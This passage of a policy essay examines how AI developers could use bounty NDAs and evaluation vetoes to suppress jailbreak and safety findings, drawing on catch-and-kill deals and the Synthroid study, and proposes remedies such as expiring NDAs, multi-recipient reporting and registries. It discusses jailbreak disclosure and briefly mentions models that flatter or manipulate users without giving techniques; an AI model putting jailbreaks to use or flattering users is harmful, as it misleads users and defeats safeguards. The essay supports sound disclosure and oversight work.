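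### What the deals have in common

McDougal promised AMI that she would tell her story to nobody else. AI bounty hunters make much the same promise when they sign an NDA, since it bars them from taking the finding to a newspaper. Like AMI, the developers don't commit to publishing what they buy.

Finders also tend to bargain from a weak position, as McDougal did. ABC, the only other outlet she was talking to, wasn't going to pay her. Someone who finds a jailbreak and won't sell it to criminals may have only one possible buyer, the developer, which sets the terms. The developer also knows when its next model will launch and whether it is about to raise money. Both affect what the finder's silence is worth, and the finder usually knows neither.

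A developer that buys a safety finding gains from silence, as AMI's friend Trump did. It can benefit even if nobody at the company decided to bury embarrassing reports, because a standard NDA that keeps every report private covers those too.

### How a jailbreak differs from a scandal

The most important difference from catch and kill is that a developer can fix the flaw it pays to learn about. Developers also pay for reports of ordinary security flaws that they expect the finder to publish eventually, so a payment is weak evidence that a developer wants to keep a finding secret.

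Publishing a safety finding can also hurt people who have no connection to the developer. McDougal's story might have lost Trump votes, but nobody could have used it to build a weapon. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a security mailing list about the file-sharing software Samba, Bagnall (2026) writes that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working attack. Even a limited announcement of a software flaw is therefore riskier, and he concludes that it is now more important for everyone to patch at the same time. That risk is less of a worry with a jailbreak that the developer has blocked on its own servers, because attackers have no patch to study.

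Other people can find the same flaw. Only a few people could have known about McDougal's alleged affair, while anyone who can use a model can look for its jailbreaks. In a discussion on the same mailing list, archived by Openwall (2026), Clemens Lang wrote that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw before its embargo ended. Another participant thought people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. Bagnall estimated that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs are now reported more than once.

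The figure is rough, comes from one project, and concerns software bugs rather than jailbreaks. It also has little bearing on incidents inside a developer or tests of its unreleased models, because outsiders can't rediscover what they can't access. In that respect, those findings are closer to McDougal's story.

Finally, bounty hunters usually know the terms before they start looking, whereas McDougal already had her story when AMI made its offer. This makes bounties fairer to finders, but they still can't tell from the published terms how much their silence is worth, which McDougal didn't know either.

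### Who is buying?

Catch and kill in the strict sense requires an intermediary. A developer that pays someone to keep quiet about its own model is instead paying hush money, as Michael Cohen did, however the contract is worded.

A broker would have a weaker excuse for secrecy than the developer. A developer can always say it bought a jailbreak report to fix the model, but a broker can't fix someone else's model. If a broker bought exclusive rights to a jailbreak and told neither the developer nor the public, it could hardly claim to be protecting users. If it did tell the developer, the deal might look like an ordinary bounty run through a platform, and what the developer did next would matter most.

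### What is silence worth?

An invented example shows why a finder might sell and why the secret might not last. Suppose publicity about a jailbreak would cost a developer $2 million. Publishing is worth $30,000 to the finder, counting the boost to her career and the satisfaction of warning people. The developer offers her $50,000 (equal to OpenAI's top reward for a biological jailbreak) for the report and her permanent silence.

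If she would otherwise have published, selling leaves her $20,000 better off and saves the developer $1.95 million. Any price between $30,000 and $2 million would have benefited both of them. At $50,000 she gets about 1% of the $1.97 million total gain, which is a poor bargain but still better for her than refusing.

Users have no say in this bargain. The sale would go through even if the warning were worth $10 million to them, because neither the developer nor the finder has to consider the users' loss.

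The developer has a harder task if several people know about the jailbreak, because one refusal to sell is enough to make it public. Suppose five people know and each has an 80% chance of selling, whatever the others do. The chance that all five sell is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

But a 33% chance of avoiding a $2 million loss may still be worth buying. That chance would be worth about $655,000, and the developer would pay an average of $200,000 for it, or four sales at $50,000 each. On average, the developer would come out only slightly ahead with eight holders and would lose money with nine.

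These figures assume that the holders decide independently. Five colleagues who always make the same decision would have an 80% chance of all selling, not 33%. But someone who learns that the other four have signed could demand far more than $50,000, because she is the only one still free to reveal the secret.

A developer that buys the silence of everyone who knows about a jailbreak can't stop someone else from discovering it. If there is a 20% chance each year that someone rediscovers and publishes it, the chance that it stays secret for three years is about 51% (0.8³). If the developer must first buy the silence of five people, each with an independent 80% chance of selling, the chance that all five sell and the jailbreak then stays secret for three years is about 17% (0.8⁸).

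The 20% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The 2017 studies of software flaws estimated how often people rediscover a flaw, but not everyone who rediscovers one will publish it. Suppose the yearly chance of rediscovery is one in three. If 60% of the people who rediscover a finding publish it, the secret has the same 20% chance of coming out each year. If only 10% publish, because most report it through the same bounty and sign the same NDA, the secret has a 90% chance of lasting three years.

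A buyer may not need the secret to last three years. If it has a 20% chance of getting out each year, it has about a 95% chance of lasting three months. That could be long enough to get past a product launch, much as AMI waited for the election.

Getting caught could change the calculation more than any of this. Niehoff asks whether revealing the effort to suppress a story can do more harm than the story itself. Suppose that revealing the payment doubles the developer's loss from $2 million to $4 million, and that rediscovery of the finding would also expose the payment. With a 49% chance of exposure over three years, buying the only finder's silence would cost the developer about $2 million on average, the same as letting her publish at once.

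Fixing the jailbreak first could also remove most of the reason to buy silence. If publicity after a fix would cost only $40,000, the developer would no longer pay $50,000 for silence alone, though it might still pay that much for the report.

### Betty Dong's thyroid study

A drug study from the 1980s is a closer precedent for AI evaluations than any tabloid deal. Flint Laboratories made Synthroid, the leading brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. In 1987, it wanted proof that Synthroid worked better than its competitors, so it approached Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), whose earlier work had favoured the drug. According to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, both sides expected the new study to favour Synthroid too.

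In May 1988, Dong signed a contract that barred her from publishing her data without the company's written consent. The clause broke UCSF's rules, but she assumed it was routine, and nobody at the university screened the contract. Boots Pharmaceuticals took over the study when it took over Flint. The study received $250,000 in funding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997).

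Dong's team gave 22 women Synthroid and three competing products in random order, each for about six weeks. By the end of 1990, the results showed that all four delivered the hormone equally well. The researchers later estimated that switching to the cheaper products could save Americans $356 million a year.

Boots spent the next four years trying to discredit the study. It sent UCSF's leaders a long list of supposed faults, including failures to follow procedures the agreed protocol had never required. Two university investigations found only minor problems. Dong submitted the paper to JAMA, which sent it to five reviewers, accepted it and planned to publish it on January 25, 1995.

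On January 13, she withdrew it, citing "impending legal action" by Boots. The company denied threatening to sue. But a university lawyer had told the researchers that UCSF would not defend them if Boots sued, although an earlier lawyer had expected the clause to cause no trouble. Boots was then trying to sell its drug business, which BASF bought that March for $1.4 billion.

Boots's new owners merged it into their subsidiary Knoll. The Wall Street Journal exposed the affair in April 1996, and in November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accused Knoll of misbranding Synthroid. Knoll then gave up its objection, and JAMA published the study in April 1997, more than six years after Dong sent Boots the results.

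The delay was expensive for patients and insurers. The Los Angeles Times put the possible cost to consumers at more than $2 billion, but that figure assumes many patients would have switched as soon as the study appeared. One specialist told the newspaper that he would still advise patients to stay on the product they were taking.

Knoll eventually paid for misleading its customers, but not for enforcing the veto. In 1999, it agreed to a $42 million settlement with a group of states and admitted no wrongdoing. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General (1999) said the company had kept its prices high by "suppressing the truth and misleading consumers." A class action produced an $87 million fund for consumers and about $46 million for insurers and others who had paid for the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Knoll Synthroid*. The three sums total about $175 million, less than a third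 of what Americans were spending on levothyroxine each year, so burying the study may well have been profitable.

The veto clause was not unusual. Rennie cites a survey of agreements at university-industry research centres, in which 53% let the sponsor delay publication and 35% let it delete information. Actual suppression seems to have been rarer. In another survey, of about 2,100 life scientists, nearly 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28% of those said they did so to slow the spread of undesired results. That is about 5% of everyone surveyed, and some of them may have acted without pressure from a sponsor.

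In several ways, Dong's contract resembles an AI evaluation contract that gives the developer a veto. The company chose a respected outsider, paid for the work and hoped to advertise a good result. It had no reason to hide anything when it signed, and wanted secrecy only after it saw the data. For contracts like this, the test of intent should therefore apply both when a developer signs and when it uses its veto.

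The company's president, Carter Eckert, also gave a safety reason for its secrecy, saying he had "stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk." AI developers could make a similar claim about an evaluation they considered misleading.

But Dong's study found that cheaper drugs worked just as well as Synthroid. Synthroid worked and the study revealed no danger, so Boots had nothing to fix. Rennie mentions a case closer to a safety finding. Nancy Olivieri was testing a drug meant to remove excess iron from the body, and had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. She became worried that the drug was losing its effect and might be dangerous, and she broke the agreement to say so at a medical meeting. The company disputed her interpretation and tried unsuccessfully to stop her. On her lawyer's advice, she would not talk to Rennie about the case.

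### How could anyone prove intent to bury?

A buyer can have an honest motive and a dishonest one at the same time. AMI published McDougal's columns, but it told the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York that its "principal purpose" was to suppress her story. Dorf makes a similar point about Trump's false business records, arguing that even if Trump also wanted to keep the affair from his wife, that would not be much of a defence as long as covering up a crime was one of his motives.

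An AI developer will nearly always have some safety reason for an NDA, so it is more useful to ask whether that reason explains the silence in a given case. A developer might fix a jailbreak within two weeks to protect users, then forbid the finder to mention it for a year because the sales team is worried about how customers will react. The quick fix would show that the developer took the flaw seriously, but it would not explain the year of silence.

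Uber's case provides an example of good evidence. McKeown cited Joseph Sullivan's words and actions as well as the false description in the NDA. Sullivan falsely told colleagues that he had informed Uber's general counsel. He and his team knew that news of the breach would "play very badly" after what Uber had told the FTC. A year later, he still called the hackers "unauthorized" in an email to the new chief executive, though the contract treated them as legitimate researchers.

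The evidence against Boots came mostly from how it behaved after seeing the results. Its representatives had visited about three times a year during the study and raised only small problems. When UCSF asked for specific ethical allegations that it could investigate, Boots didn't respond. In 1995, while Dong's paper remained unpublished, Boots employees published an analysis of her data that reached the opposite conclusion and did not acknowledge her team. The company's use of the data casts doubt on its claim that they were worthless.

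Rennie also asks what Boots would have done if Synthroid had won, and finds it hard to believe that the company would have fought publication for so long. He was not neutral, since he was JAMA's deputy editor and based at UCSF, though he had not known the researchers before. But his question is a good one and applies equally to an AI developer.

Several kinds of evidence would suggest that a developer had bought a safety finding to bury it:

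- The price or the end of the embargo depended on a launch or a share sale, not on the flaw's severity or the time needed for a fix.
- Nobody passed the report to the staff who could fix the model.
- The contract or invoice misdescribed the finding or the payment.
- Executives told a regulator, an evaluator or investors something that they knew the finding contradicted.
- The developer let people publicise tests that its model had passed but regularly refused when they wanted to publicise failures.

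A broad NDA would be much weaker evidence, and delay is ambiguous too. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of withheld drug trials, describes a trial of the menopause drug tibolone in breast cancer patients that stopped early because the drug increased the risk that cancer would return. According to a German television programme, the manufacturer told regulators, ethics committees, study centres and participants, but the results weren't published for another year and a half. Doctors outside the study could have used the information sooner. But the company had warned the people in immediate danger, so the delay alone doesn't prove that it meant to hide the risk.

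The developer would hold most of the useful evidence. Prosecutors got AMI's admissions, a criminal trial brought out Uber's messages, and Dong had a newspaper reporter willing to investigate and a university with its own records. A freelance researcher may have only a contract and a few emails. If a developer refused to let her publish, she could ask other finders whether it had treated them the same way, but their NDAs might stop them from answering.

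## What would make findings harder to bury?

Most of the proposed remedies would change a few terms of bounties and evaluation contracts. They would cost developers little money, but developers would have to agree to them, and the present terms suit developers well. Two remedies depend less on developers' goodwill: sending a finding to several organisations at once, and announcing a test before anyone knows the result.

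### NDAs that expire

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a bounty's NDA should cover harmful answers and the full prompts that produced them. But they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the jailbreak or a responsible disclosure period has passed. Under those terms, Anthropic could no longer use its biological bounty's NDA to keep a researcher quiet indefinitely about a jailbreak it had fixed.

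The time limit matters as much as the fix because, if an NDA ended only with a fix, a developer could extend it by not fixing the jailbreak or by saying that close variants still worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't specify a number of days. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, generally waits no more than 60 days after telling a developer about a security vulnerability in a public system before disclosing it, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026). These vulnerabilities include universal jailbreaks. Transluce will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

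For behavioural flaws, such as a model that flatters or manipulates its users, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. One factor is whether public knowledge of the flaw would help people choose safer products. Treating these flaws differently is sensible, because an attacker gains little from learning that a chatbot flatters its users.

Developers can object that some techniques stay dangerous for longer than 60 days. Transluce makes an exception for details that would do more harm than good, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can patch every copy. A developer could abuse this exception if it decided what was too dangerous to mention, but Transluce's policy leaves that decision to the finder.

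Expiring NDAs might also lower rewards. If a developer that had paid $50,000 for a jailbreak under a permanent NDA offered only $30,000 under a 60-day one, the $20,000 cut would suggest how much of the original price had been for silence.

### Exceptions for governments and other developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to let researchers notify government institutions and report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects. The first exception would stop developers from using NDAs to hide serious findings from officials. The second would protect the users of other companies' models. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks already lets researchers warn other developers, so the second exception is workable.

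Each extra recipient could leak the technique, though, and a developer may not want a rival to have proof that its safeguards failed. Developers also have a reason to resist the government exception after the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. An exception would therefore need to name the agencies it covers and specify how researchers should send the details securely. Otherwise, a cautious researcher might not use it.

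### Grades that outsiders can check

Even without an NDA, a developer can bury a report by giving it a low severity grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in biology or cybersecurity to judge whether a submission counts as severe. A finder who disagreed with the developer's grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

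Outside appeals have some precedent. Longpre and colleagues describe an event at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference where participants tested a model against a written statement of what it was meant to do, and an independent panel settled disputes about their reports. The event showed that the procedure could work with a large group, though a developer has more at stake in a dispute about its flagship model than in a conference exercise.

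Attackers might learn from a published rubric which biological questions a developer considers most dangerous. The developer could reduce that risk by publishing the criteria and keeping the test questions private. Appeals would also take up scarce experts' time. A small fee, refunded to anyone who won, might discourage hopeless appeals.

### A public count

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want statistics on how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take. Developers could usefully add the number of findings they have refused to let anyone publish. Suppose a company received 400 reports in a year, confirmed 30 and fixed 26. Finders asked to publish 20 of the fixed ones, and the company refused 17 times. Attackers would learn nothing useful from those figures, but customers could see that the company was using its NDA mostly for jailbreaks it had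 already fixed.

If developers published only the number of safety reports they received, the figure would be misleading. A company that invites more testing will probably receive more reports, so it could look worse than a competitor that ignores them. Publishing the number of testers as well would help. Outsiders could check a developer's own count only if someone else held copies of the reports.

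Many of the findings that companies receive may be worthless. Apple capped the number of open reports in its bug bounty after a flood of unvalidated AI-generated findings, according to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026). Such a cap can keep staff from being overwhelmed, but it can also delay a genuine warning. Companies that cap reports should therefore publish how many they turned away.

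### Safe harbor for good-faith research

A company can more easily impose an NDA on a researcher who fears being sued. PayPal once offered legal reassurance only to people who reported flaws through a programme that required silence. A safe harbor that covered every good-faith researcher, whether or not they had joined a bounty programme, would remove this pressure to accept an NDA.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended that developers protect people who test their systems responsibly. In July 2026, five government cybersecurity bodies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published guidance on running disclosure programmes, which included safe-harbor language for security research generally, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. Jailbreak researchers may not benefit even where companies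 follow this advice, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

Transluce gives developers a reason to protect researchers. It may publish findings without first notifying the developer if the developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.

The main objection is that someone trying to build a weapon could claim to be a researcher. A developer can require people to report promptly, keep the harmful answers private and stop once they have proved their point, but it can't always tell from a conversation whether someone is really a researcher. A developer also can't waive criminal law. Possessing AI-generated sexual images of children may be illegal even for someone who only wants to report that a model produces them.

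### Sending one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI, an open-source website launched on July 1, 2026, helps people who find a problem send the same report to several organisations. Longpre and colleagues built it after surveying 12 existing reporting systems. They counted nine that allowed public disclosure, but this makes the systems sound more open than they are, because the count includes any system with a route to publication. For example, it includes OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, even though OpenAI's rules have required people to get the company's permission before publishing.

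The existing forms for reporting AI flaws varied widely. MITRE, a non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems, had a form with 53 fields, while OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a researcher warning a dozen organisations about one flaw could spend a day or more filling in forms.

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14 were academics. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted it to be short, while the organisations receiving the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. The team settled on six required fields and up to 30 in all, with most questions appearing only when relevant.

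Filing a report through FLARE-AI takes eight steps. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs the finder to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise the finder identifies the affected system and describes the flaw and its effects. Contact details are optional. Finally, the finder downloads the report and chooses who should get it. Based on the answers, the site suggests recipients such as developers, public incident databases and the CERT Coordination Center.

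FLARE-AI does not keep its own copy, so the finder stays in control. The form also asks whether the finder plans to publish. In a sample report about extracting part of an OpenAI model, the finder intends to disclose the flaw within 30 days and lists both OpenAI and a general flaw database as recipients. OpenAI would know from the start that it was not the only recipient and that it had limited time before the planned disclosure.

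Sending a finding to several organisations at once makes exclusive control much harder to buy. Suppose a finder sends a jailbreak to its developer, two rival developers and CERT. If the developer then pays her to sign an NDA, the two rivals and CERT still have the report. The developer would need agreements with all three, and CERT usually publishes after 45 days.

But a bounty hunter who has already signed an NDA can't safely use FLARE-AI for a finding the NDA covers. Someone who uses it before signing may lose the chance of a reward, since developers that pay for biological jailbreaks want confidentiality. The tool is therefore most useful to people who weren't going to sell their findings. Sending a working biological jailbreak to a dozen inboxes would also be reckless, so the most dangerous findings are better sent to a few trusted recipients.

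There is little evidence yet that FLARE-AI has changed what happens to reports. At launch, it was a demonstration that sent reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take part. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called it early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, one of its connections is to VINCE, CERT's platform for coordinating fixes. CERT's experts review the reports they receive and, if they think it warranted, contact the affected companies and can issue a public notice. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published count of reports sent through FLARE-AI or of flaws fixed as a result.

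Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, raised two concerns about reporting schemes in the WIRED article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). The schemes can attract a flood of trivial complaints, and they need the backing of credible, authoritative organisations.

Congress could supply some of that backing. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, announced a bill in June 2026 to create a voluntary federal reporting programme. The version in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (Ross, 2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. It would not require developers to report anything, free researchers from NDAs, or expressly require the database to be public.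 The bill does not appear to have become law by December.

### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create a third-party organisation to handle jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities and grade every report on one rubric, with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for developers to make a reasonable attempt at a fix. When the embargo ended, the finder could publish with credit and would receive a bounty from a pool funded by the developers.

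This would make findings harder to suppress in several ways. The developer would no longer judge its own failures or decide when its rivals learned about them. It would also lose its power as the only lawful buyer, because the finder's reward would not depend on pleasing the company whose failure she had found.

The bounties would be affordable. At OpenAI's current top reward of $50,000, 100 universal jailbreaks a year would cost $5 million, or $1 million each for five developers. But the clearinghouse would have to decide when two jailbreaks counted as the same, since combining simple techniques can produce many of them. It would also need money for secure computers and specialists, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who would pay for those.

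*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, offers one possible model. It proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Pooling the money would stop any one company from acting alone to punish the clearinghouse, but the Forum is an industry group, and its members might all object to the same statistics. It would be safer for developers to commit several years' money in advance, with no right to withdraw it because of what the clearinghouse publishes.

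Government funding would reduce dependence on developers but has its own risks. In April 2025, US officials extended MITRE's contract to run the CVE programme, which gives software flaws their standard reference numbers, only about a day before it was due to expire.

The clearinghouse could also bury findings. Under the proposal, people who submit findings would still be bound by NDAs, though narrower ones than developers use now. If every researcher had to go through the clearinghouse, a single organisation could keep a finding quiet by extending an embargo or grading a jailbreak as minor. Government bodies that received early notice might also want some flaws kept secret, because intelligence agencies use software flaws.

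Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the US government launched in July 2026, partly illustrates the problem. It collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The law firm advised companies to consider what would happen to confidential information they shared, since the government had not yet issued guidance. The participating open-source groups and infrastructure companies were unnamed, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*.

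The non-profit Protect Democracy asked the government for records showing the terms on which AI companies participate in Gold Eagle, along with documents about a separate framework for reviewing models before release. The government found 30 relevant records and withheld all of them in full (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). Experts cited in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had overstated what Gold Eagle could do, but that it might help organisations decide what to patch first. Withholding the records doesn't show that Gold Eagle is burying flaws, but outsiders can't tell which reports it leaves out, or why.

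An AI clearinghouse could avoid this by publishing its rules and setting a maximum embargo that neither developers nor officials could extend alone. It should also count the reports it holds, including those it has rejected, and let finders take their reports elsewhere if it misses its own deadline.

### Evaluation contracts without a veto

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has written a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people misuse biology, helped write it. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when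 it considers disclosure appropriate, so that the developer can't present SecureBio's results out of context.

Terms like these would have protected Betty Dong's thyroid study from its sponsor's veto. However, the evaluator still decides what to publish, and may be cautious to keep its access.

A developer that dislikes the terms can also refuse access or choose a more accommodating evaluator. Transluce acknowledges in its policy that some evaluations may come with binding NDAs that prevent it from following its usual practices, and says it will then try to keep to the spirit of those practices. The standard would be much stronger if regulators or large customers gave no weight to evaluations done under a veto, because developers would then have a commercial reason to accept it.

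### Registering tests in advance

Even a contract without a veto may not help if nobody outside knows that a test took place. Medicine has tried to solve this by having researchers register a trial's design in a public database before they enrol the first patient, so anyone can later see whether its results are missing. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that weren't registered in advance.

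The psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues showed in 2008 why a complete list matters. They compared 74 FDA-registered antidepressant studies with the published literature. The FDA considered 38 of the studies positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every study had succeeded.

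A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results within about a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of these trials and had met the deadline for 41%. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The FDA could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone by the time the study came out in 2020. Sponsors still left many results unpublished, even though registration made the missing ones easy to count.

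A registry for AI evaluations could work similarly. Before testing began, the evaluator would record who was testing which model, for what risk, and when they expected to publish. If the date passed without a report, the developer and evaluator would have to explain why. METR's agreements for its *Frontier Risk Report* let a company withdraw without publicly announcing it, and a registry entry would make such a withdrawal visible.

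Developers would object to revealing unreleased models, but they could register tests under a code name and identify the model on release, or after a fixed period if they never release it. They also run too many internal tests to register them all, so registration could reasonably start with outside evaluations and any test a developer plans to cite as evidence of safety.

Jailbreaks fit this system less well, because nobody can register a discovery before making it. But a developer could register each bounty contest, with its dates and number of participants, and report the outcome afterwards. If 50 people spent three months attacking a model and the developer never announced a result, customers would at least know to ask for one.
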